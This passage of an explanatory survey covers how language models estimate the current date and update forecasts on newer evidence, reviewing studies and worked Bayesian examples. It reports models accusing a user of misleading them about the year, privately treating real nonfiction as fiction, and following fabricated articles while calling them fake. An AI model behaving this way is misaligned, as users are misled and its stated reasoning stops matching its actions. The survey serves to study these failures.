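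The year implied by a model's use of tense is an estimate of its training cutoff. Text written in 2022 refers to 2025 as the future, so a model whose training data stops in 2023 has seen hardly any text that refers to 2025 as the past. The month-level version of the test was slightly more accurate on average, but it was off by five years for one model.

For the second measure, the researchers asked for the current year with ten differently worded prompts and averaged the answers. Before conversational training, the answers from OLMo2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the training, the model answered 2023 every time it gave a year. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the training conversations, it answered 2223. So the stated year depends heavily on the dates in a fairly small set of example conversations,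 whereas the tense pattern comes from all of the training text.

The year a model states and the year implied by its tense also respond differently to a prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2-1B on conversations that began by stating the current year, then told it that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its tense matched the target in only 1.7%.

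Those figures make the tense pattern look more rigid than it is for years near the model's cutoff. The 1.7% is six of the 351 target years. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six were among those twelve years, and a model that ignored the prompt would have matched only one. The prompt therefore worked about half the time in that range. It never worked for years that users are unlikely to need, such as 1950 and 2200. Results also vary a lot between models. Prompting the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 shifted its stated year every time and its implied year for 53% of targets, but the implied year of the 9-billion version shifted for only 1%.

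Editing the model's weights directly let the researchers move the implied year over the full range, but barely changed the stated year. The model seems to have no single stored date to correct. The experiment didn't involve forecasting, so it is unclear how much this affects a forecast. A model could plausibly state that the year is 2026 and still reason as if the events of 2025 had yet to happen, but the tense of one verb is weak evidence for that.

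### Estimating the date from the cutoff

If nothing in the prompt gives the date, the model has to guess, and its cutoff is a poor guess because it is always too early. Nobody can use a model until its training has finished. A sensible estimate adds the delay between cutoff and release, then about half the time for which people use the model:

today ≈ cutoff + delay to release + ½ × time in use.

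The half comes from assuming that questions arrive evenly over the period of use, so that an average one arrives in the middle.

Developers publish the cutoffs, and the research organisation Epoch AI lists release dates. OpenAI gives GPT-5's cutoff as 30 September 2024, and the Claude dates below are the training cutoffs in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Where a developer gives only a month, the delay runs from the end of that month.

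| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 13 May 2024 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 5.6 |
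| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 |

How long a model stays in use is harder to determine. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 describes it as the previous model and recommends GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025, so GPT-5 was the recommended choice for only about three months. An Anthropic help page from around April or May 2026 announced that Sonnet 4.5 would soon be removed from its app, about seven or eight months after release. But Anthropic was still listing Claude Opus 3 alongside Fable 5 in June 2026 or later, nearly three years after Opus 3's cutoff of August 2023.

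Twelve months of use after release is a reasonable middle assumption. For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, this puts the estimated current date 10.2 + 6 = 16.2 months after the cutoff, in early February 2026. If questions arrive evenly over those twelve months, a given question has a 40% chance of coming in 2025, a 60% chance of coming in 2026, and no chance of coming in 2024, the year of the cutoff. If most users leave when the next model appears, the estimate moves back to about late September 2025.

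GPT-5 could not have known its own delay, because it was released after its training data ended, but it could have used GPT-4o's delay of 6.4 months. Adding that and then another six months to GPT-5's September 2024 cutoff gives October 2025. This is about four months earlier than the estimate with the true delay, but still far better than assuming the date is September 2024. However, if a model places its cutoff eight months too early, its estimate of today's date will also be eight months too early.

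Any dated text in the prompt improves on this. A search result from 20 July 2026 shows that today is 20 July or later, provided the date on the page is right. A question that asks what will happen "by 31 December 2026" was presumably written before then. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, the newest page in the April snapshot gives only a lower limit on today's date, and a debater that mistakes the page's date for today's will conclude that its evidence is fresh.

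### Whether a particular fact still holds

Even with both dates right, a model has to judge each fact separately. The June 2023 inflation rate in FinDendro is a fixed historical figure, apart from revisions. The best score on a benchmark may last a fortnight. A simple model of this assumes that in any short interval dt, a fact has a probability λ dt of changing, however long it has already held. The chance S(t) that it has survived for t months then falls at the rate dS/dt = −λS. Since S(0) = 1,

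S(t) = exp(−λt).

The formula assumes that λ stays constant over time, so a fact that has held for a year is as likely to change next month as a new one. It also leaves out the possibility that a fact changes and then changes back. Someone has to estimate λ, usually by counting past changes in the same fact or in similar ones.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, provides such a count. GPT-4 led from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. Over 28 months this is about 0.6 a month, so the chance that a leader is still ahead three months later is

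exp(−0.607 × 3) = 0.16.

The rate is based on only 17 changes, so it is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, which puts the chance between 10% and 25%. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so counting only clear differences would lower the rate somewhat.

Epoch AI's list of the longest leads provides a check on the formula. Of the 16 completed leads after GPT-4's, only o1's (98 days) and o1-mini's (96) lasted at least three months. That is 12%, reasonably close to the formula's result. But a model's information usually ends partway through a lead rather than on the day a new leader takes over, and then the formula does much worse. The same leader would still be in place three months later only if the information ended in about the first week of o1's lead or the first five days of o1-mini's. That is roughly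 12 days out of some 750, or less than 2%.

The discrepancy comes from the formula's assumption that a fact's age has no effect on how likely it is to change. Companies release models at fairly regular intervals, so a leader that has been ahead for two months is already due to be overtaken. For facts of this kind, the formula overestimates the chance that old information is still correct. A forecaster who knows how long the current leader has been ahead can use that to make a better estimate.

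The rate also changes over time, so a model's estimate of it goes out of date along with its list of leading models. GPT-4's lead lasted 352 days. Training data that ended in early 2024 would have included one change of leader in almost a year. A model using that data would have estimated λ at about 0.09 a month and given a leader a 77% chance of staying ahead for three months.

Some changes also have a date known in advance. A model in the previous section missed Tom Wolf's departure as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, when his term was scheduled to end. For office-holders, the scheduled end of a term is therefore a better guide than a constant rate, although the constant-rate formula is still reasonable for resignations and dismissals.

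If today's date is uncertain, the model should average exp(−λt) over the possible values of t. For GPT-5, whose information is between 10.2 and 22.2 months old, the average chance that the leader in its training data is still ahead is about 0.03% at Epoch AI's rate. For a post that changes hands at random about once every four years, the average chance that the same person still holds it is 72%. The model should therefore treat the first fact as almost certainly out of date and the second as probably still true, and a blanket warning that its knowledge may be outdated doesn't distinguish between them.

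ARC-AGI-3 was about a month old at the time of the April snapshot, so the debater with that snapshot has too little history to estimate how often new records are set. If it borrowed the rate from Epoch AI's index, it would expect 1.8 new records by 31 July and give the 0.50% record in its snapshot a 16% chance of still standing then. There were two new records, which raised the top score from 0.50% to 30.16%. The size of that jump matters more to the forecast than the number of records, and the formula doesn't predict it. But the formula does show that the debater should not build its case on 0.50% as the current state of the art.

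To make that calculation, a model has to notice the dates in its search results and use them. Ordinary dates barely changed the answers in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, which is discouraging about whether models use them. But the experiment didn't ask models to estimate the age of a page, so it can't show whether they misjudged the age or ignored it. A more direct test would give a model today's date and the same April pages with and without their dates, then ask how old each page is and how likely its main fact is to be current. If the model estimates the ages well but gives a benchmark record and a governor's time in office the same chance of still being current, it is misjudging how quickly each fact changes (λ) rather than the age of the page (t).

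## How a model changes a forecast when shown newer evidence

Take away the opponent for now. The debater with the April snapshot forecasts 5%, and then someone adds one line to its prompt: Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 on 24 July. For illustration, assume that this justifies moving to 50% (the next section gives the formula for a correct update). The model could respond in at least five ways:

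| Response | New forecast | What the model does with the 30.16% |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 50% | Gives it the weight it deserves |
| Under-updating | 15% | Accepts it but stays close to the old forecast |
| Overreaction | 95% | Takes one jump as near-proof of another |
| Rejection | 5% | Dismisses it as an error, a trick or fiction |
| Partial acceptance | 15% | Accepts it but still assumes that OpenAI's best score is April's 0.43% |

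Under-updating and partial acceptance can produce the same forecast, so a researcher has to read the model's reasons or ask it related questions to tell them apart. A researcher also can't tell from the outcome which update was correct. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September, so the model that overreacted and forecast 95% gets a Brier score of 0.0025, while a model that updated correctly gets 0.25. To show that 95% was too high, a researcher needs either a large set of questions or an independent standard for how far the forecast should have moved.

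### Small models and the Metaculus crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used changes in a human crowd's forecasts as the standard for how a model should update its own. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The questions are yes/no questions from Metaculus that date from after October 2023 and have at least 100 individual forecasts each. The researchers treated new comments on a question as signs that something relevant had happened. They then searched Google for articles from the week before each comment and kept the one most similar to it. The model sees only the question's title and the article's headline.

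Each model forecasts twice, in separate runs. The first prompt gives the date the question opened, and the second gives a news item and its date. Both times the model picks a number from 1 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability. They label the change in probability "up", "down" or "still" and check whether the crowd's forecast moved the same way between those dates.

The models were three small reasoning models from DeepSeek and three matching models without the reasoning training. The table shows the share of pairs where the model and the crowd agreed on the direction. For the last column, the prompt included every news item since the question opened, not just the latest one.

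| Model family and parameters | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | With reasoning training and all news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

These figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models often get the direction right. With three labels, random guessing agrees with the crowd a third of the time on average, whatever the mix of labels. Given only the latest news item, four of the six models did worse than that, and the other two were too close to a third to rule out luck. Measuring confidence from the models' token probabilities gave much the same results.

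Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. A forecast counts as "still" only if it doesn't change at all, but the model forecasts in steps of about ten percentage points, while the crowd's forecast can move by one. A model that correctly judged that a headline should move the forecast by two points would give the same number twice, and the scoring would count that as an error. Random variation between the two runs also makes some unchanged forecasts appear to move.

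The models did better when the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all ("still"), instead of asking for probabilities. The larger Qwen model then agreed with the crowd on 47% of pairs and the Llama model on 49%, which is better than random guessing. But both models strongly favoured "still", and the paper doesn't report how a program that always gave the same answer would score. If the crowd's forecast stayed still in half the pairs, always answering "still" would score 50%. The models' scores may therefore reflect a sensible default that most headlines change little, rather than an ability to tell which ones matter.

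The paper's other main conclusion is that models move too little, which may well be true, but the measures can't establish it. The main measure is the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's. It implies a typical gap of about 15 points, but it is the same whether the model moved too little or too much. A second measure shows that every model's forecast was further from the crowd's after the news than before, which could result from moving too little or in the wrong direction. The researchers' formula for the crowd's confidence also distorts the comparison, because it turns 50% into 0.50 but 90% into only 0.70. A model that moved from 50% to 90% together with the crowd would seem to have moved twice as far as the crowd did.

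The result for longer series of news is more convincing because the comparison with the crowd is much fairer. The crowd's movement reflects everything that happened after the question opened, while a model given only the latest headline sees just part of that. Supplying all the news items should therefore have raised agreement with the crowd, but agreement fell for both larger reasoning models. When the models were asked outright for the direction, the Llama model's agreement dropped from 49% to 44%, and the larger Qwen model answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 before. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models give old and new items equal weight or lose track in the longer prompt. Adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt brought no measurable gain either.

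These results don't show how a frontier model updates. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may fail because it misreads the scale or can't connect a headline to the question, and a much larger model may have neither problem. Reasoning training alone raised agreement by 9 and 12 percentage points in the two larger pairs, with the same evidence in the prompt, so capability matters. Larger models also made much better use of expiry dates than smaller ones in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. Frontier models might therefore update much better than the models in EvolveCast, or they might make different mistakes.

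### Larger models with news and market prices

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* tests larger models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news snippets and market prices. For 100 of the events, the researchers also removed the news, the prices or both. Average Brier scores were best with both and worst with neither. Prices alone did almost as well as both together, but adding the news made forecast quality less variable. News seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and it made some individual forecasts worse.

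On markets that resolved "yes", the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market price in their prompt. Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100%, even when the market price was near 100%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. The paper attributes the lower probabilities to the news sources. But this result compares the models with the market, not forecasts with and without news, so it can't show what caused the lower probabilities.

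A model that updates cautiously isn't necessarily updating too little. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5's probabilities matched the observed frequencies better than the market's did, with an average calibration error of 0.042 against 0.069. Llama 4 Scout, however, had a clearly worse Brier score than the market (0.219 against 0.187), so it probably gave the market price too little weight.

The models differed more in how well they combined evidence than in how well they extracted it. A judge model graded their written reasoning from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence from the sources, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining it and Gemini scored 3.19. Human raters differed from the judge by about 0.4 points on average, so the 0.95-point gap is probably real. Both models had the same snippets, so the gap reflects a difference in capability rather than information.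 A weaker debater with July's data might quote the 30.16% figure correctly and still make a poor forecast from it.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked more closely at how news can do harm. They took 150 resolved questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six categories, and had four models answer them with and without up to ten news snippets. The snippets all came from before the question's creation date. Adding up the four models' results gives the number of correct answers out of 100 in each category:

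| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |

The overall changes were small. GPT-5 went from 94 correct answers out of 150 to 99, while the other three models each lost between three and six. The changes within categories look larger, but all four models answered the same 25 questions in each category, so a few misleading snippets could explain a drop like the one in entertainment.

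Accuracy is the safer measure here because the Brier scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no" and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the models seem to have used "confidence" in two ways. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which is apparently the probability of "yes". In another, a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.85, which Karkar and Chopra describe as high confidence.

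They identify three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

- Recency bias means giving recent news too much weight against longer trends. On whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model went from "no" to "yes" after reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets.
- Rumour overweighting means treating speculation as if it were settled. A model answered that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely.
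- Definition drift means that the news changes what the model takes the question to be about. Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model first took MATS to be an academic programme, which was right. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model switched to that.

The tariff case looks like overreaction, since the headlines described a possibility and the question required an actual policy. The share index case is less clear, because the model moved from 34% to 54% on news that the index was close to the threshold, and one wrong outcome doesn't prove that it moved too far. In the definition drift case, the news was about something else, so the problem wasn't really how far the model moved. Karkar and Chopra illustrate each failure with one question and don't count how often it occurred, so it is unclear which failure matters most.

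### Keeping a written record of the evidence

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) has the model revise a written summary after each new piece of evidence, whereas most forecasting systems put all the search results into one prompt and ask for a probability at the end. The system, called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, starts at 50%. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching the web or opening a page, and writes out its belief state, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. The result of the action goes into the prompt for the next step, and the model submits a forecast after at most ten steps. The system runs five separate trials and averages their forecasts in log odds.

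One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one trial, the model first lowered its forecast to 5%, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% after finding that President Trump had signed an order to change the name and that Google Maps had adopted the new name. Several more searches found nothing decisive and did not change the forecast. The model then found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to replace. It submitted a final forecast of 28%, and the answer turned out to be no.

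Finding the order multiplied the odds by about 35, and the fixed images divided them by about five. This process is only loosely Bayesian, since the model never calculates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes or no. It writes down a new probability that seems to fit. The final forecasts also varied widely across the five trials on this question, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In experiments such as EvolveCast, which compare one run before the news with one run after it, much of an apparent update could therefore be variation between runs.

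Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions by changing one part at a time. The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and mostly concern news events. Dataset questions ask whether a figure such as a share price will rise. The full system scored 77.1 on market questions and 61.8 on dataset questions, without access to the crowd's forecasts. Each change had this effect:

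| Change | Market questions | Dataset questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7 (not significant) | −4.6 |
| All searches at once, not in sequence | +1.7 (not significant) | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No belief state | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Kimi instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.9 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.8 | −0.8 (not significant) | −2.3 |

Removing the belief state worsened the ordinary Brier score from about 0.052 to 0.065 on market questions and from 0.146 to 0.175 on dataset questions. Murphy describes the belief state as almost as important as web search, which is fair for the average. On market questions, however, search mattered more than three times as much, and running all the searches at once did slightly better than searching step by step. The ARC-AGI-3 question is much closer to a market question than to a question about a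 share price, so the case for revising its forecast step by step is weaker.

One possible reason the belief state helps is that writing out the evidence on both sides at every step stops the latest result from dominating. The benefit doesn't come from a shorter prompt, because the system also keeps the full history of searches and results. Just asking for more structured reasoning doesn't seem to be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a prompt that made models set out their reasoning in detail barely changed their Brier scores. Murphy also cites a test of 38 prompts in which instructions to reason in explicitly Bayesian terms made forecasts worse.

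In the table, removing search reduced accuracy on market questions more than twice as much as switching to either weaker model, which gives a rough comparison between evidence and capability. The experiment changes only one of the two at a time, so it can't show whether a weaker model gains as much from search as a stronger one does. It measures whether the final forecasts were more accurate, not whether each revision was the right size. Murphy acknowledges that nearly all the tests used one model and past questions.

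### True news that models treat as false

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was still 2024 and suggested he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users replied with similar stories about trying to convince models of facts such as who held political office.

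*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a first-hand account on the forum LessWrong, describes a less visible case. A newsletter writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The model edited the text, although the summary of its reasoning called it a purely fictional scenario set in 2025. In another forum discussion, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, one comment reports seeing such reasoning often, and another raises the possibility that it is a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

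These anecdotes, most of them about one model, can't show how common the problem is. The newsletter case is more worrying for forecasting because the disbelief appeared only in the model's reasoning. A model could likewise accept the July score only as part of a story, treat the question as an exercise, and still produce a normal-looking forecast.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested this more systematically in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, giving five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, real and fabricated news from 2026. The models could not check the news against memory. When asked without search about some twenty dated events of 2026, all five answered "unknown" every time. When asked directly whether a passage was fabricated, they said yes to the fabrications but also to nearly half of the genuine news.

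These doubts had little effect on the forecasts. When the prompt included a fabricated article, 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article switched to agree with it, depending on the model. A model may therefore follow an article even if it calls the article fake, so a debater's stated doubts about a source are poor evidence that it ignored the source.

Genuine articles changed forecasts about a third as often as fabricated ones. The fabricated articles all supported a chosen direction, while an ordinary news story may have little bearing on the question, so the difference doesn't show that models distrust true news.

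A forecasting system can, however, discard evidence that a model doubts. Zhang and Stadie tried a filter in which a judge model removed passages it flagged as fabricated. Combined with a second safeguard, the filter discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the decisions when none of the news was fabricated. If the debater with the April snapshot used such a filter, a true report of Opus 5's score might never reach it.

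*LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, found that frontier models often label a claim "ambiguous" when the evidence in the prompt is enough to show that it is false. In one example, the official minutes of a meeting contradicted the claim, but the model labeled it ambiguous because there was no explicit denial. A forecaster with the same habit would probably update too little on new evidence, because news reports rarely rule out the alternatives explicitly.

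None of these experiments directly measures whether a model believes that a real recent event happened. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a measure that could be adapted for this. The researchers ask a model whether a named thing is real or fictional, begin its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Asking whether Claude Opus 5 is real or fictional, with and without the July article in the prompt, would show how much the article changes the model's answer. This method doesn't rely on the model's account of its own beliefs, but it does require access to token probabilities.

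### When new text conflicts with memory

It is surprising that Gemini 3 rejected the date. Zhang and Stadie's summary of earlier research reports that when the text in a prompt conflicts with a model's memory, models tend to follow the text if it is coherent. How strongly they follow it depends on its style and amount. Models can often detect misleading text when answering factual questions, but detecting it doesn't change their answers. For example, models often abandoned correct answers when Ahmed and colleagues gave them outdated documents.

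A possible explanation is that Karpathy contradicted the model in conversation, whereas these experiments mostly supply documents. The model did change its position when it saw search results. If that is right, a dated page may persuade an opposing debater more easily than a bare statement that the record is now 30.16%. But this rests on a single anecdote, and nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

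For most forecasting questions, newer evidence can differ from older evidence without contradicting it. A best score of 0.50% in April and one of 30.16% in July are both true. They conflict only if the model treats April as the present, so the date it assumes matters.

The two figures still support different forecasts, and models don't always handle such conflicts well. Zhang and Stadie gave models two fabricated articles that argued for opposite outcomes. The models made more confident forecasts than they had without the articles, in the direction of whichever article they gave more weight, although it would have been sensible to stay near the original forecast. In one example, changing the order of the articles reversed the forecast. The models mentioned the conflict in their written rationales but didn't account for it in their forecasts. A model whose prompt contains both April's pages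 and July's could have the same difficulty, although the dates would give it a good reason to prefer the later ones.

Partial acceptance is the least studied of the five responses. Models are good at keeping closely related forecasts consistent within one prompt. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested this with pairs of outcomes in which one implies the other, such as bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 and above $200,000. The models gave the more demanding outcome an equal or lower probability in at least 90% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 99.9%. But a debater that learns about Opus 5 also needs to revise beliefs that nobody has mentioned, such as how fast scores are rising and what rival companies have probably achieved since April.

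Researchers could test for this by adding the July score to the prompt and then asking about those other beliefs in separate conversations. They could ask how likely it is that some model will score above 20% by December, and the answer should now be 100%. They could also ask for OpenAI's best score so far, and 0.43% should no longer be the model's best guess. If the model gets the first right but still answers 0.43% to the second, it has accepted the new score without updating its other beliefs to match.

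## What one model learns from another's forecast, reasons and sources

In the previous section, the July score appeared in the older-data party's prompt. In a debate, it comes from an opponent, who might send a probability, a written rationale or the article itself. How much the older-data party should change its forecast depends on which of these it receives and how much of the opponent's evidence it already has.

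### How far a correct update goes

Bayes' rule gives the probability of "yes" after new evidence E:

P(yes | E) = P(E | yes) × P(yes) / P(E).

The same rule holds for "no". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is hard to estimate:

P(yes | E) / P(no | E) = [P(yes) / P(no)] × [P(E | yes) / P(E | no)].

The left side is the new odds, and the first bracket is the old odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

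posterior log odds = prior log odds + ln(likelihood ratio).

For the ARC-AGI-3 question, suppose the chance of seeing a score of about 30% by the end of July is 60% if some model will pass 50% by December, and 5% if none will. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 12. A debater that starts at 5% and learns of the score moves from −2.94 to −2.94 + 2.48 = −0.46 in log odds, which is a probability of 39%. Reaching the 50% forecast in the previous section would have required a ratio of 19.

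The table compares this with three mistakes. The last column assumes that 39% is the true probability.

| What the older-data party does | Forecast | Actual Brier score | Brier score if the answer had been no | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the July score | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Moves half as far in log odds | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Updates correctly | 39% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
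| Counts the July score twice | 88% | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

The 88% comes from a debater that reads the July article and moves to 39%. It then sees that its opponent also says 39% and counts this as further evidence with a ratio of 12, although the opponent's forecast rests on the same article. Double counting gets the best actual score only because the event happened. Its expected score is the worst of the four, even worse than that of ignoring the July score.

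### When to adopt the other party's forecast

The older-data party should adopt the newer-data party's forecast if the newer-data party has all the same information plus the July results, starts from the same assumptions, reasons well and reports honestly. The newer forecast of 39% already reflects the April evidence, so splitting the difference at 22% would count that evidence twice.

The gap between the two forecasts also shows how strong the missing evidence is. In log odds, the gap is −0.46 − (−2.94) = 2.48, or ln 12. From this number alone, the model with older data can work out that its opponent's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 12, but not what the evidence is.

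Those conditions often fail. If the newer-data party is the weaker model, its 39% may be a misjudgement, and a stronger opponent would do better to take the July score and work out its own forecast. A July search may also miss pages that an April search found, so each party may have something the other lacks. If the private evidence on each side is independent once the outcome is fixed, the correct combination is

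pooled log odds = A's log odds + B's log odds − log odds from the shared evidence alone.

Each party's forecast already includes the shared evidence, so adding the two counts it twice, and the subtraction removes one copy.

Suppose the shared evidence alone supports a forecast of 5%, and only the older-data party has found the ARC Prize Foundation's account of how models eventually mastered its first benchmark. If that account doubles the odds, the older-data party forecasts 9.5%. Its opponent forecasts 39%. The pooled forecast is 56%, higher than either party's own. Without subtracting the shared evidence, it would be 6%, because the low starting point would count twice. Double counting can push a forecast down as well as up, depending on the evidence the parties share.

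A forecast higher than both debaters' original forecasts may therefore be right (56%) or badly wrong (88%). To tell which, a researcher has to know what evidence each debater had.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe a case that looks like double counting. In their system, three copies of a model get partly different documents, make forecasts, then read one another's forecasts and rationales and forecast again. One question was whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November. All three copies had news reports of strikes on 13 June 2025 and forecast 98%. After the exchange, two copies moved to 99.5%, which multiplied their odds by about four, and the third moved to 99.8%, which multiplied its odds by about ten, although the reports all described the same event.

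The answer was no. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents had misunderstood what counted as a strike under the question's rules, so most of the error was already in the original 98% forecast. But the exchange made the forecast worse, and the system's final 99.6% had a log loss of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for 98%.

Double counting can also happen when a debater's own evidence comes back to it. In another of their examples, an agent cited a second agent's revised forecast as corroboration, but the second agent had revised it after reading a figure that the first had supplied. (It's unclear how the first agent knew about the revision, since the agents were supposed to revise simultaneously.)

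### A number, a rationale or a document

A bare "yes" or "no" can leave out everything that matters. At 5% and 39%, both ARC-AGI-3 debaters would answer "no", and the older-data party would learn nothing about July. The other options carry more:

| What the debater sends | What the recipient learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How strong the sender thinks its evidence is | Whether the evidence overlaps with the recipient's, and whether the sender judged it well |
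| Rationale | Which facts the sender used and how it weighed them | Whether the facts are accurate, and what the sender left out |
| Document | The facts in their original context, often with a date and source | How they fit with the sender's other evidence |

A model can learn things from another's rationale that it can't learn from the forecast alone. Li and colleagues asked three agents whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to the public sale of a cryptocurrency called Monad. Two agents said 97% and 93%, citing reports of huge demand. The third had the official sale page, which listed about $276 million, and said 1%. If the first two had seen only the forecasts, they would have found a two-to-one majority in their favour. They had confused the currency's total valuation with the amount buyers had committed, and both switched to 1% after reading the rationales.

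Rationales may also help when nobody has new facts. Three agents were asked whether Gemini 3.0 would be released "on" 28 November 2025, and all of them knew that it had come out on 18 November. They read "on" as "by" and gave probabilities of 93% to 97%. In the second round, all three said 3%. Li and colleagues credit the exchange of rationales, but every first-round rationale rested on the same misreading, so rereading the question might have been enough. Seeing only each other's probabilities would probably have made the agents more confident in their mistake.

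The advantage of a document is that the recipient can check it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the newer-data party would claim a 30% score even if no model had achieved one, perhaps because it misread a table. If it always reports a real score, the claim has a likelihood ratio of

(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 6.4,

and the correct forecast is 25%, not 39%. With a 15% chance of a false claim, the correct forecast is 15%, the same as for the debater that moved only half as far as it should. What looks like under-updating may therefore be reasonable distrust of an unsupported claim. The original article largely removes that reason for caution, and it can also show which harness produced the score. That only helps if the model checks it, and the previous section gave several examples of models following articles they should have doubted.

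### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

In theory, two perfectly rational people can learn a lot from each other's probabilities alone. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

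The proof averages over all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between the two debaters. If the first debater's forecast of 5% is common knowledge, that debater would forecast 5% in every one of those situations, whatever evidence it had. The event's average probability across them must therefore be 5%. By the same argument, if the second debater's forecast of 39% is common knowledge, the average must be 39%. The average can't be both, so the two forecasts can't both be common knowledge and still differ.

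Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how two people reach that point. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies people who take turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear. According to the summary in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), the two always eventually stop changing their minds, and by then they agree.

The 1982 paper shows that, for any number n, there is a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree on the last. The repetitions still carry information, because a party that doesn't change its forecast reveals that it lacks the evidence that would have changed it. So if the party with older data says 5% three times in a row, that alone doesn't prove it is ignoring its opponent.

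The forecast they agree on may also be worse than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and forecast the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, whatever they see. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's forecasts, although sharing their results would give them the answer.

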